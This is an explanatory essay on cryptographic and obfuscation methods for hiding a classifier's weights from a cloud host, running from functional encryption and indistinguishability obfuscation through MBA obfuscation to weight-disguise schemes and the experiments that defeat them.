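Goss and colleagues tried to achieve this with schemes for inner products, which are weighted sums. One of them, by Abdalla and others, uses a mathematical group with a generator g, in which recovering a large exponent from a power of g is infeasible. Let the bias be a fourth weight, and append a 1 to every email. The master key is a list of random numbers s, one for each weight. To encrypt the weights, the owner picks a random r and publishes gʳ along with

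$$c_i = g^{r s_i + w_i}$$

The key for an email x is the single number s · x. With it, the host can cancel the random part:

$$\frac{c_1^{x_1} c_2^{x_2} c_3^{x_3} c_4^{x_4}}{(g^r)^{s \cdot x}} = g^{w \cdot x}$$

Scores are small numbers, so the host can find w · x by trying exponents until one matches.

Each new email needs its own key, and making one requires s. A host that has s can divide each cᵢ by (gʳ)^sᵢ to get g^wᵢ, and from that recover the weight. Goss and colleagues also considered the usual arrangement, which encrypts the email and issues a key for the weights. The host then has to raise ciphertexts to the powers 3, −2, 5 and −4, which are the weights, so it needs them in plaintext. Some other schemes hide both the email and the weights, but they need secret keys to encode both, and one of those keys can be derived from the other.

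The owner could keep the master key s and send the host a key for each email. If s were (7, 11, 2, 5), the key for the email (1, 4, 2, 1) would be 7 + 44 + 4 + 5 = 60. Computing this key takes as many steps as computing the score, and real master keys contain far larger numbers, so the owner would do less work by computing the score itself. Each key also gives the host a linear equation in s, so a host with keys for as many linearly independent emails as there are weights can solve for s.

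Functional encryption schemes for general functions exist in theory. In 2020 Goss and colleagues reported estimates that even the simplest functions would take several minutes and gigabytes of memory. They also cited impossibility results implying that whoever encrypts the input must share a secret key with whoever issues the function keys. Those results do not directly cover the spam filter, because the email can be public and only the function's parameters need hiding, not its general form.

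### Matrix branching programs

Goss and colleagues also examined matrix branching programs, which turn arithmetic into a chain of matrix multiplications. A number a becomes

$$M(a) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ a & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying M(a) by M(b) gives M(a + b), and a longer chain with some fixed matrices in between gives M(ab). To hide the numbers, the owner picks random invertible matrices R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, and replaces the i-th matrix in the chain with

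$$R_{i-1} M_i R_i^{-1}$$

When the host multiplies the chain, each mask cancels with its inverse. If the owner makes the first and last masks the identity matrix, the product is the correct result.

The host also has to insert emails into the chain, so it must have access to the masked versions of both M(0) and M(1) at each position. M(1) − M(0) is zero except for a single 1, so the difference between the masked versions is one column of the left-hand mask multiplied by one row of the right-hand mask's inverse. This reveals both the column and the row up to a scaling factor. Two 3 × 3 masks contain 18 unknown numbers, and Goss and colleagues ran experiments suggesting that such equations reduce the unknowns to five. They were unsure how much this matters, since even one unknown can mask a value, but warned that an attacker might combine equations from several inputs.

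Cryptographers have tried to remove such leaks by encrypting the matrices with graded encoding schemes. These resemble homomorphic encryption, but the host can sometimes test whether a result is zero, which gives it a readable answer. Goss and colleagues found the schemes extremely slow and cited doubts about their security. Researchers still pursued them because they seemed to offer a way to obfuscate any program.

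### The impossibility of a general black box

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, had already given Sandia's black-box requirement a precise form, called virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially longer and slower. For every efficient attacker A there must also be an efficient simulator S such that

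$$\left|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^P(1^{|P|}) = 1]\right| \le \alpha(|P|)$$

The attacker has the obfuscated program, while the simulator has only the length of P and the ability to query P. The function α must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial. The simulator can then use queries to answer any yes-or-no question almost as well as the attacker can from the code.

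Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. Their proof uses two secret random strings, α (unrelated to the function above) and β, and two programs. Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β.

Someone who has obfuscated copies of both can give C to D as input and get 1. If C is replaced with a program that always returns zeros, D returns 0. Someone who can only query the programs cannot tell the two cases apart without guessing α, which is infeasible if α has 128 random bits. Stronger obfuscation cannot prevent the attack, because the attack only requires that the obfuscated programs still work. Barak and colleagues then merged C and D into one program with a switch, so the result covers single programs too.

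Barak and colleagues built this program to defeat obfuscators, and it doesn't resemble a spam filter. Their theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but leaves open whether someone can obfuscate a particular one. In *On the Impossibility of Cryptography Alone for Privacy-Preserving Cloud Computing*, van Dijk and Juels note that cryptographers have obfuscated some special cases, such as point functions, which accept one secret input and reject all others. But restricting the obfuscator to a simpler class of programs does not necessarily help. Barak and colleagues extended their theorem to threshold circuits of constant depth, which compare sums with thresholds in a few layers, much as a simple neural network does.

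The toy filter can be obfuscated perfectly, but only because its exact scores already give away its weights. Barak and colleagues observe that any function that someone can learn exactly from queries is trivial to obfuscate. For this filter, the obfuscated program can simply contain the plain weights, since the host could have found them by querying. Virtual black-box security would be more useful to the owner of a classifier that is hard to rebuild from its answers.

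### Several clients and one cloud

Van Dijk and Juels used the theorem in 2010 to argue that encryption cannot protect many ordinary cloud services. They consider one cloud that stores data for clients who are often offline, and they classify services by who may read the results. In private single-client computing, only one client learns the output. Their example is a program that prepares a tax return from a client's encrypted financial records, which fully homomorphic encryption makes possible.

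In private multi-client computing, the cloud combines data from several clients, and each client controls which functions of its data the others may learn. Van Dijk and Juels prove that a general system of this kind would be a general obfuscator. To obfuscate a program g, Alice encrypts its code as her private data and attaches a rule that allows only one function, F, which runs the encrypted code on any input Bob supplies. Bob gets the ciphertext and a key that decrypts F's output. He can run g on any input, but the system's privacy guarantee prevents him from learning anything else about it, so Alice has obfuscated g. Since g could be any program, this contradicts Barak and colleagues' theorem that no general obfuscator exists.

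This result need not apply to our email provider. The provider owns the classifier, uses it and holds the key, so it counts as a single client, and homomorphic encryption is enough. Although the emails come from other people, van Dijk and Juels allow a single client's input to include data that others have encrypted under the client's public key.

If the provider sells its spam filter to other companies and lets them decrypt the answers while the provider is offline, a customer who colludes with the cloud is in Bob's position, with the weights as Alice's data. The cloud alone is in that position if it holds a key to the answers so that it can delete spam. No general method can give black-box security in these arrangements, although a method might exist for a particular classifier.

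The argument also depends on treating the cloud as one party. Two companies that hold shares of the weights and do not collude can release scores to customers without giving anyone a program to inspect. An owner who stays online can also refuse to release suspicious answers, as the provider in *SONNI* does. Van Dijk and Juels themselves suggest distributed computing and tamper-resistant hardware as alternatives.

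### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their theorem does not rule out, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, an efficient attacker cannot tell their obfuscated versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, compare this to putting a formula in a standard form. The expressions (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy are equal, and writing both as 4xy hides which one the author started with. Standard forms of long formulas can be too large to write down, so the obfuscator produces random-looking versions that no efficient test can match to their originals.

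This definition guarantees little about a secret constant. If the toy filter outputs exact scores, only one set of weights gives those scores, and an obfuscator that printed the weights openly could still meet the definition. If the filter outputs only "spam" or "legitimate", then (3, −2, 5, −4) and (6, −4, 10, −8) behave identically, and the obfuscator must hide which of them the owner used. However, a spammer can use either set to get spam through. In a neural network with max(0, y) between its layers, the owner can likewise double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out without changing any answer.

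Such an obfuscator is still useful because it hides at least as much as any other method that produces a program of similar size. Suppose there is a version of the filter, Q, that conceals its weights. The owner pads the original filter, P, to the length of Q and obfuscates it. The result is indistinguishable from an obfuscation of Q, which anyone who had Q could have made, so it reveals no more than Q does. The owner doesn't have to find Q to get this protection, but doesn't learn whether Q exists either.

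Cryptographers who use indistinguishability obfuscation to hide a key design the program so that a version without the key would behave the same way, or nearly so. From this they conclude that the obfuscated program hides the key. A trained classifier has no equivalent version without the information in its weights, so this technique does not easily apply to it.

The first mathematical candidate for such an obfuscator appeared in 2013 and relied on multilinear maps, which are closely related to graded encoding. Jain and colleagues describe years of attacks and repairs that followed. Their own construction was the first to rest entirely on problems that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. It assumes that three things are hard:

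- Solving linear equations modulo a large prime when a small fraction of them contain random errors. This differs from learning with errors, where every equation has a small error.
- Distinguishing truly random bits from the output of a very simple generator, each of whose output bits depends on a fixed number of input bits.
- Recognising a certain relationship between hidden exponents in groups that come from elliptic curves.

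A quantum computer could break the construction by attacking its elliptic-curve part, and nobody has found a replacement whose security is as well founded. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), the main open question in the field is whether a quantum-resistant obfuscator exists. They write that every lattice-based candidate needs new, non-standard assumptions, and that researchers have broken many of these.

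### Attempts to build an obfuscator

Jain and colleagues left practical efficiency as an open problem. Their construction builds functional encryption and then converts it into an obfuscator. In the usual conversion, the program runs a nested copy of the encryption algorithm for each bit of input. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace these nested encryptions with matrix multiplications, using a lattice scheme that needs a new assumption called all-product LWE. They estimate that this makes the conversion at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster.

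The improvement is large mainly because the old method was so slow. Suegami and colleagues also estimate that the conversion now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the time needed to run the obfuscated program. If the conversion took one nanosecond, the whole run would take at least 10²⁴ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ years. Decryption in the underlying functional encryption scheme takes up nearly all of that time. The paper, last revised in June 2026, still describes indistinguishability obfuscation as "far from practical".

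The team's software can finish because it does much less than the full scheme. Suegami (2025), *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, lists among the software's limitations that it hides only a key written into the program, not the whole program, and that it supports only linear operations on the encrypted part. Even so, *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a Zero Knowledge newsletter based on an interview with the developers, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file.

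A 4-bit circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so the owner could list its answers in a 16-row table, which would reveal nothing beyond the circuit's behaviour. The toy filter needs nine bits of input if each of its three counts can go up to seven, and a filter that examines thousands of words needs thousands of bits. An obfuscator would be useful only at sizes like that, where a table of answers would be impossibly large.

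PSE's *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap of the Ethereum Foundation research group behind this work, set a target of at least 64 input bits for the third quarter. It described this as the first practical obfuscation "beyond lookup-table scale" and listed the whole programme as 10% complete. Reaching the target would be a large advance, but 64 bits can hold only eight characters of an email.

Theorists have made more progress on the size of obfuscated programs, but this has not made the programs fast enough to use. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, by Jain, Jin and colleagues, reviews constructions in which the size depends on the length of the input but not on how long the program runs.

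### From a theorem to a working program

Barak and colleagues' definition allows the obfuscated program to be slower by any polynomial factor. With a factor of n¹⁰, a program of size 1,000 could take 10³⁰ times as long and still satisfy the definition. The definition of "negligible" likewise describes what happens as programs or keys grow, without specifying how large they must be. An owner therefore needs separate estimates of the running time and of the key sizes that give adequate security. Suegami warns that the parameters in the Diamond iO software might be too optimistic about security.

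The software must also match the mathematics. Suegami's team found that they could not prove the security of the random-looking function they first designed for their implementation. Multi-party computation can also fail through more ordinary programming mistakes. If a program writes both clouds' shares to a common error log, anyone who reads the log can add them to recover the hidden values, even though the theorem about random shares still holds.

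A public contest in late 2024 showed that an implementation can fail badly. The Ethereum Foundation and two partners offered a prize for undoing an obfuscator based on a proposal by Canetti, Chamon and colleagues in *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*. The obfuscator repeatedly replaces small parts of a program with different but equivalent operations. The organisers generated a random program with 1,024 operations on 64 bits, obfuscated it into one with more than 200,000 operations, and challenged people to reduce it to 1,024 or fewer.

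Killari (2025), in *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty*, describes doing so with a standard method for optimising code. Killari's program stored the shortest way to write every calculation with up to three operations and four variables. It then searched the obfuscated code for short passages to replace with stored versions, shuffling independent lines to find more matches. This reduced the code to 1,023 operations and later to fewer than 800, below the size of the original.

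The organisers told Killari that a bug had made the obfuscator easier to defeat, and began work on a new version. Canetti and colleagues had anticipated this kind of attack and argued that a correct implementation would resist it. But local mixing has no security proof, so a better attack might break even a version without the bug.

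## Obfuscated code and the experiments that undo it

The obfuscators that companies apply to commercial software also lack security proofs. No method can turn every program into a black box, so these tools are designed only to make code slow and tedious to understand.

With its bias moved to the other side of the comparison, the toy filter marks an email as spam if the weighted sum of its features, s, is more than 4. A disassembler turns machine code into readable instructions, so anyone who has one can find the line in ordinary compiled code that compares s with 4. An obfuscator can hide the 4 in three main ways.

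Opaque control flow surrounds the comparison with misleading branches. For example, x(x + 1) is even for every whole number x, so a branch taken only when x(x + 1) is odd never runs. The obfuscator can fill that branch with a misleading comparison of s with 9. It can also use control-flow flattening, which cuts the program into blocks and puts them in a loop that uses a changing number to choose the next block, so the order of the code no longer matches the order in which it runs.

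Encoding data keeps the 4 out of the program file. The program might store 94 and combine it with 90 using XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The result is 4, which the program then uses as normal.

Mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA) combines ordinary arithmetic with bit-by-bit operations, so the program can make the comparison without storing or decoding the 4.

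### Hiding the threshold with an identity

MBA relies on identities such as

$$x + y = (x \text{ AND } y) + (x \text{ OR } y)$$

AND gives a 1 in each binary position where both numbers have a 1, and OR gives a 1 where at least one of them does. If x is 5 and y is 3, their binary forms are 101 and 011, so x AND y is 001 (1 in decimal) and x OR y is 111 (7 in decimal). These add up to 8, the same as 5 + 3. The identity x + y = (x AND y) + (x OR y) holds for all whole numbers because two 1s in the same position give a 1 in both AND and OR, while a single 1 gives a 1 only in OR.

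To hide the threshold, the owner adds 83 to both sides of s > 4, which gives s + 83 > 87, and then applies the identity:

$$(s \text{ AND } 83) + (s \text{ OR } 83) > 87$$

The example email, which scored 1 with the bias included, has s = 5. The left side is then 1 + 87 = 88, so the email is spam. If s were 4, the left side would be 0 + 87 = 87, and the email would be legitimate.

Anyone who recognises the identity can undo it by subtracting 83 from 87, so obfuscators layer many identities. Goss and colleagues give an example in which seven lines of such arithmetic combine an input with the number 92, although 92 appears in none of them.

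### Sandia's generator

An attacker may know the published identities, so Goss and colleagues wrote a program that generates new ones. It starts from a truth table, which lists the value of each expression for every combination of single bits:

| x | y | x AND y | x OR y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program then looks for multipliers, one for each column, that make every row add up to zero. Here 1, 1, −1 and −1 work, so x + y − (x AND y) − (x OR y) = 0. The set of all such lists of multipliers is called the null space of the table. AND and OR treat every bit position alike, so an identity of this kind that holds for single bits also holds for longer numbers.

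For a more complicated rule, the generator makes up random Boolean expressions in several variables and adds the target, such as w + x + y + z, to the table. If the null space contains no usable rule for the target, the generator starts again with new expressions. The owner can then hide a constant by replacing x, y and z with random numbers that add up to it.

On a laptop, the generator took at best 0.009 seconds to write a rule for a sum of four variables, 0.03 seconds for five and 0.06 seconds for six. These times don't include running a classifier that uses the rule. Depending on the settings, the generator discarded between 30% and more than 95% of its attempts, and with some settings it found no rule within 20 seconds. The rules averaged between about 10 and 77 terms, so a rule replaces a few additions with dozens of operations.

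### Multiplication and decimals

A classifier multiplies at least as often as it adds, and multiplication fits MBA badly. In a product, every bit of x affects every bit of y, so a table of single bits is no longer enough. Identities do exist, such as

$$xy = (x \text{ AND } y)(x \text{ OR } y) + (x \text{ AND NOT } y)(y \text{ AND NOT } x)$$

With 5 and 3, this gives 1 × 7 + 4 × 2 = 15. However, it replaces one multiplication with two. Goss and colleagues expected rules whose derivation cancels terms to be the strongest, but they had no way to generate them.

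They had more success with fixed weights. To disguise 3x + 5y, the owner multiplies the x column of the table by 3 and the y column by 5, and looks for rules as before. But anyone who can evaluate the disguised expression can set x to 1 and y to 0 and get 3, the weight on x.

Most classifiers also use floating-point numbers, which computers store as a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. Applying AND to those bits doesn't correspond to any sensible arithmetic. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by converting each number into a whole number more than 2,000 bits long. It then replaces multiplication with shifts and additions, obfuscates the additions, and converts the result back to floating point.

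In tests on seven neural networks, the obfuscated versions gave the same outputs as the originals but ran about 62 times slower on average. Obfuscating only a tenth of the floating-point operations still made the networks about 40 times slower. Goss and colleagues' view that obfuscation is fast therefore doesn't hold for this kind of obfuscation.

### White-box cryptography

White-box cryptography obfuscates encryption software. A video player, for example, may have to decrypt films without revealing the key to the player's owner. The programmer replaces the steps that use the key with lookup tables whose entries are computed using the key. This is practical because ciphers work on small pieces of data. One step of AES, a standard cipher, handles 8 bits at a time, so a table for it needs only 256 entries.

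A classifier's arithmetic uses longer numbers, and a table that multiplied any 32-bit input by one secret weight would need more than four billion entries. The classifier would need such a table for every weight. Goss and colleagues thought addition could plausibly be split into smaller steps, but did not see how to split multiplication. Most white-box methods also can't handle branches that depend on the input. The tables have a poor security record even for ciphers, and Goss and colleagues cite many attacks on them.

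### Deobfuscation experiments

The attacks on MBA that Goss and colleagues could cite in 2020 came from a 2017 thesis by Ninon Eyrolles. One program used rewriting rules to simplify an obfuscated version of x XOR 92 in about 12 seconds. Another analysed the expression bit by bit and took about 61 seconds when x had 12 bits. The first program failed without the exact rules the obfuscator had used, which was a reason to generate many new rules.

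Newer tools do not need the rules. If an expression is a sum of Boolean terms, its values on single bits determine it completely, so an attacker can fill in the same kind of table that Sandia's generator uses and write down the simplest expression that matches. Hu and colleagues list developer-reported success rates of 99.7% for GAMBA, 84.4% for ProMBA and 76.3% for XSmir, mostly on whole-number expressions.

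Hu and colleagues then ran these tools on 200 expressions from their own obfuscated networks. With the mildest settings, the success rates fell to 64.7%, 57.1% and 36.2%, and stronger settings reduced them further. They also tried BTD, which reconstructs neural networks from compiled code. It rebuilt every function in the unprotected networks but only 4.51% of those in the obfuscated ones.

These failures show only that each tool could not break the scheme within its time limit, which was 60 seconds for XSmir and about an hour for the other two. They are weaker evidence than the successes, which prove that someone can break the scheme with that much effort. The tools were also designed for whole numbers, and their developers may adapt them. Hu and colleagues did not test whether someone watching the program's memory could read the weights. In their worked example, both operands are ordinary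 floating-point numbers just before the disguised addition, and so is the result just after it.

Findings that AI cannot reverse obfuscated code can quickly go out of date. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) reports that ChatGPT 4.5 could not undo code that combined control-flow flattening, misleading branches and disguised arithmetic. The model identified the overall structure but wrongly simplified a multiplication involving a hidden constant to "input − 1".

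*TraceLift* (Fu and Gao, November 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 12 functions with similar layers of obfuscation plus code that rewrites itself as it runs. Given only the obfuscated code, the model recovered none of them. Fu and Gao then ran each function, recorded what it did, and removed the instructions that had no effect on the result. When the model's reconstruction was wrong, they showed it the first step where its values differed from the real ones. With this help, the same model recovered 11 of the 12 functions within three rounds of corrections, though 12 is a small sample.

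Results from models that mainly read code are more mixed:

- *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of about 2.1 million obfuscated programs, made from 2,092 originals. At the highest level of obfuscation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 63% on a measure of how well it preserved the program's meaning. That is an average similarity, so it does not show how often a particular constant survived, and the models in the study are now old.
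- *OASIF* (2026) reports a success rate of about 62% on code protected with VMProtect, a commercial product that translates a program into instructions for an invented processor.
- *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether models could find security-relevant values in source code. Most models had a 100% success rate against advanced structural obfuscation, but they failed once the values were XOR-encrypted, even with the key in the code.

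A host can read the constant from memory once the program has decoded it, so the last result does not help against a host, although it looks encouraging for encoded data.

### Whether obfuscation buys enough time

Defenders of obfuscation can accept all these results. They argue that it is worthwhile if it makes an attack take a lot of work, and that the owner can release a newly disguised version before the attacker finishes.

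The security company Elastic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on programs protected with Tigress, a widely used obfuscator. It found that language models could defeat various levels of obfuscation, but that heavy obfuscation greatly increased the time and money they needed. Elastic also found that countermeasures aimed at these models were cheap and quick to develop. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) adds that unfamiliar techniques disrupt AI agents because the agents rely on patterns from their training.

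Renewing the protection can be cheap too. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to rewrite programs so that other AI systems miss their security flaws. One-time preparation cost $731 and took about 433 hours. After that, rewriting each program cost $1.94 and took 45 minutes on average. Hiding flaws is a different task from hiding constants, but the figures give an idea of what AI-written obfuscation costs.

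Attackers are also getting faster. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models two reverse-engineering tasks that 48 people had already attempted. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood the programs about as well as the ten best people on each task. The models took about 11 minutes, while the people took 75 minutes on one task and 47 on the other. The study did not test obfuscation or let anyone run the programs, so it measures only the speed of skilled reading. Still, an owner who estimated in 2020 how many weeks an expert would need to undo an obfuscation should now expect a much shorter delay.

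Salim (2026), in Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, describes a customer who declared obfuscation finished after an AI model recovered the hidden strings in one of the customer's protected libraries. After a few weeks of experiments with AI agents, Salim concluded that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

A cloud host is in a stronger position than the attackers in most of these studies, because it can choose the inputs and record the memory during each run. That record leaves out misleading branches that never run, and it shows encoded constants in decoded form. MBA holds up better, because the threshold need not appear in memory. But the host can still use the method that recovers weights from exact scores, by comparing the stored value for an empty email with the one for an email that contains a single "winner". Even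 if the program stores s + 83 instead of s, the two values differ by 3, which is the weight. A more complicated encoding would require more work from the host, but the program would have to keep the weights and sums encoded throughout, including during every multiplication.

A host that watches a neural network run has another advantage, since any valid input normally passes through the whole network. In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) used this to reconstruct compiled networks by watching their memory, and used a language model to identify the operations. They rebuilt nearly identical copies of 88 executables after correcting some errors. On the four networks they timed, identifying the operations and their settings took between 41 seconds and about five minutes. These results show that compilation alone gives little protection. None of the programs was obfuscated, so the results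 don't show how much protection obfuscation would add, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that it could defeat parts of their method.

Renewal also helps less against a host, which can keep old copies of the program just as it can keep old ciphertexts. Obfuscating the filter again does not change its weights, so if the email provider does this every week but retrains the filter once a year, a host that breaks the first copy has the weights inside all 52 versions. Renewal helps only if the provider retrains the filter faster than the host can break a copy, and the new weights differ enough that the old ones are of little use to a spammer.

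## Disguised weights and the experiments that recover them

Weight disguise changes a network's weights instead of its code. The owner converts the network into one with different weights but the same outputs, and the host runs it with ordinary software.

### Rewriting a network without changing its answers

Suppose the email provider replaces the toy filter with a small neural network that has two hidden units, A and B. Each unit computes a weighted sum y and outputs max(0, y).

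| | "winner" | "meeting" | Links | Bias | Weight in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 3 | −2 | 5 | −4 | 2 |
| Unit B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The next layer multiplies the outputs of A and B by the weights in the last column and adds 2. For the email (1, 4, 2), unit A outputs 1 and unit B outputs 3, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 + 2 = 1, and the email is spam.

The order of the units makes no difference. The owner can store B's weights first and A's second, as long as it also swaps the 2 and the −1 in the next layer. The score is then −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 2, which is still 1. If the owner swapped only the hidden units, the score would be 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 + 2 = 7. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, give the general rule:

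$$W_1' = PW_1, \qquad b_1' = Pb_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2P^{T}$$

Here W₁ and b₁ are the hidden layer's weights and biases, and W₂ is the next layer's weights. The matrix P reorders the units, and its transpose Pᵀ restores the original order.

Other changes cancel out in the same way, including the doubling and halving of weights mentioned earlier. Some layers, such as the attention layers of transformers (the networks behind language models), multiply two weight matrices, U and V, with no nonlinear function in between. The owner can pick any invertible matrix A and store UA and A⁻¹V instead, since their product is still UV.

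The successful attacks work by comparison. Guessing the right disguise is infeasible, since even 100 units have more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders.

### A working copy is already useful

A host can use the reordered network without undoing the reordering, because the network gives every email the same score as the original. A spammer who obtained a copy could keep altering a message until its score fell below zero, without learning that unit A originally came first.

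Reordering alone therefore does not protect a model from someone who only wants to run it, though it can hinder uses that depend on the original order, such as combining the model with others. To prevent the host from using its copy, the owner has to withhold something the network needs.

One option is to make the network accept only secretly transformed inputs. The email provider could reorder the three counts, so that (1, 4, 2) reaches the host as (2, 1, 4), and reorder the weights to match. A host that did not know the order could not prepare its own emails for the network. In this small example, the host could soon discover the order by sending the provider an email with 17 links and seeing where the 17 appears. Another option is to keep part of the calculation in trusted hardware.

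### Schemes that transform the inputs too

The Secure Transformer Inference Protocol, or STIP, relies on secretly reordered inputs. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, describe it as an arrangement between a user, a model owner and a third party that runs the model. The user picks a secret permutation π and gives it to the owner, who applies it to the weights before sending them to the third party. The user applies π to each prompt as well. If x is the prompt in numerical form and W is a weight matrix, the third party computes

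$$(x\pi)(\pi^{T}W) = xW$$

The permutation cancels, and the third party does the same multiplications as it would without protection. STIP assumes that neither the user nor the owner gives π to the third party. Our email provider is both user and owner, so it could keep π secret. But π stays the same for every prompt, and Belikov and Fedotov point out that if W is public, anyone can compare it with πᵀW and work out π.

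Equivariant encryption, a method from the company Nesa, uses a similar principle. It transforms the data and the network together so that the layers still work, and Nesa claims almost no loss of speed. Although the method is called encryption, the host does ordinary arithmetic on transformed numbers, which makes it much faster than homomorphic encryption. Nesa presents it mainly as a way to keep users' data private.

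In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present AloePri, which is "covariant" in that it transforms the data and the weights together. The client secretly renumbers the model's vocabulary, so that the number for "winner" might stand for "invoice", and rearranges the model's input and output tables to match. To hide the renumbering, the client adds random noise to the weights and multiplies them by invertible matrices, then uploads the result to the cloud. AloePri assumes that the host runs the service correctly but tries to learn what it can.

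Lin and colleagues tested AloePri on a model with 671 billion parameters and report accuracy losses of between 0 and 3.5% and the same speed as unprotected inference. The attacks they tried recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens (words and word fragments). These are good results for AloePri's purpose, which is to hide prompts and responses. They don't show how well it would hide an owner's weights, because recovering weights is a different task.

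GELO, Belikov and Fedotov's own system, leaves the weights exposed. A trusted processor mixes the inputs in a batch and sends the mixtures to an ordinary GPU. For the inputs (1, 4, 2) and (3, 0, 1), for example, it might send their sum, (4, 4, 3), and their difference, (−2, 4, 1). With the weights (3, −2, 5), the GPU then gets weighted sums of 19 and −9. The trusted processor halves the sum and difference of these two numbers to get 5 and 14, the correct weighted sums for the original inputs. GELO uses a new random mixture for every batch.

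In a benchmark of this step alone, GELO increased running time by about 20 to 33% at most batch sizes. An unoptimised prototype running a full language model processed 669 tokens a second, compared with 3,679 without protection. The slowdown came mainly from moving data between processors.

### ArrowCloak and its security argument

ArrowCloak, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, does protect weights. They designed it for models that run on a customer's own device, where a small area of trusted hardware sits beside a GPU that the customer can inspect. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, explain how it works. ArrowCloak treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow w with a length and a direction. It replaces the i-th arrow with

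$$p_i w_i + q_i v$$

and then shuffles the columns. The secret numbers pᵢ and qᵢ are different for each column, but the secret arrow v, called the mask, is the same for all of them. The GPU multiplies the inputs by the disguised columns, and the trusted hardware subtracts the mask's contribution, rescales the results and puts them back in order.

The mask was a response to an earlier attack by the same team. Many older schemes only shuffled and rescaled the columns. This leaves the columns' directions unchanged, so Wang and colleagues could match each disguised column to one in a public model.

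By Liu and colleagues' count, ArrowCloak's corrections take 0.2% of the arithmetic that the trusted hardware would need to do the protected multiplications itself. But a low operation count does not guarantee a fast system, because arithmetic is a small part of the delay. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a prototype in which one block of a language model took 923 milliseconds under ArrowCloak. The GPU's computation took about 6 of these, and data transfers and the work inside the trusted hardware took nearly all the rest. Better software would reduce the delay.

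Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as learning with errors, the problem behind most homomorphic encryption. Liu and colleagues found that the argument goes in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like a learning-with-errors equation, which doesn't show that the equation is hard to solve. They also made a scaling mistake when converting the weights to whole numbers, and their matrices and errors depend on one another, whereas the standard problem requires them to be independent.

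A scheme with a faulty proof may still be hard to break, so the attack experiments matter more.

### How a public model gives the disguise away

Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so owners usually start from a public model and fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own data. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically made changes 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the public weights, measured by the overall magnitude of the matrices.

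Suppose the public model has the weight matrix on the left, and fine-tuning adds 0.1 to each number on the diagonal. The owner then swaps the rows to disguise the result:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.1 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2.1 \\ 1.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

An attacker with the public matrix can see that the row (0, 2.1) is much closer to (0, 2) than to (1, 0). Moving each row to the position of its public counterpart recovers the fine-tuned matrix exactly, because the disguise changed only the order of the rows. The attacker therefore learns both changes of 0.1, which are all that the owner added.

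Guo and colleagues prove that the attacker recovers the fine-tuned weights with no error if the fine-tuning change is smaller than half of a margin, δ. This margin is the smallest distance between the public matrix and any reordering of it, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. Swapping the rows of the public matrix here changes its four entries by 1, 2, 1 and 2, so δ is the square root of 10, or about 3.16. The fine-tuning change is 0.14, well below half of δ, which is 1.58.

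The disguised matrix is 0.14 away from the public one in the correct order and at least 3.16 − 0.14 = 3.02 away in any other order, so an attacker who chooses the closest order always chooses correctly.

The theorem's guarantee applies only to matching by distance, because the margin measures distance. The matching method that Guo and colleagues describe compares the angles between rows, so it also needs the rows to point in different directions. For example, it cannot distinguish the public rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), which point the same way, although their margin is 1.41.

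### Experiments on model merging

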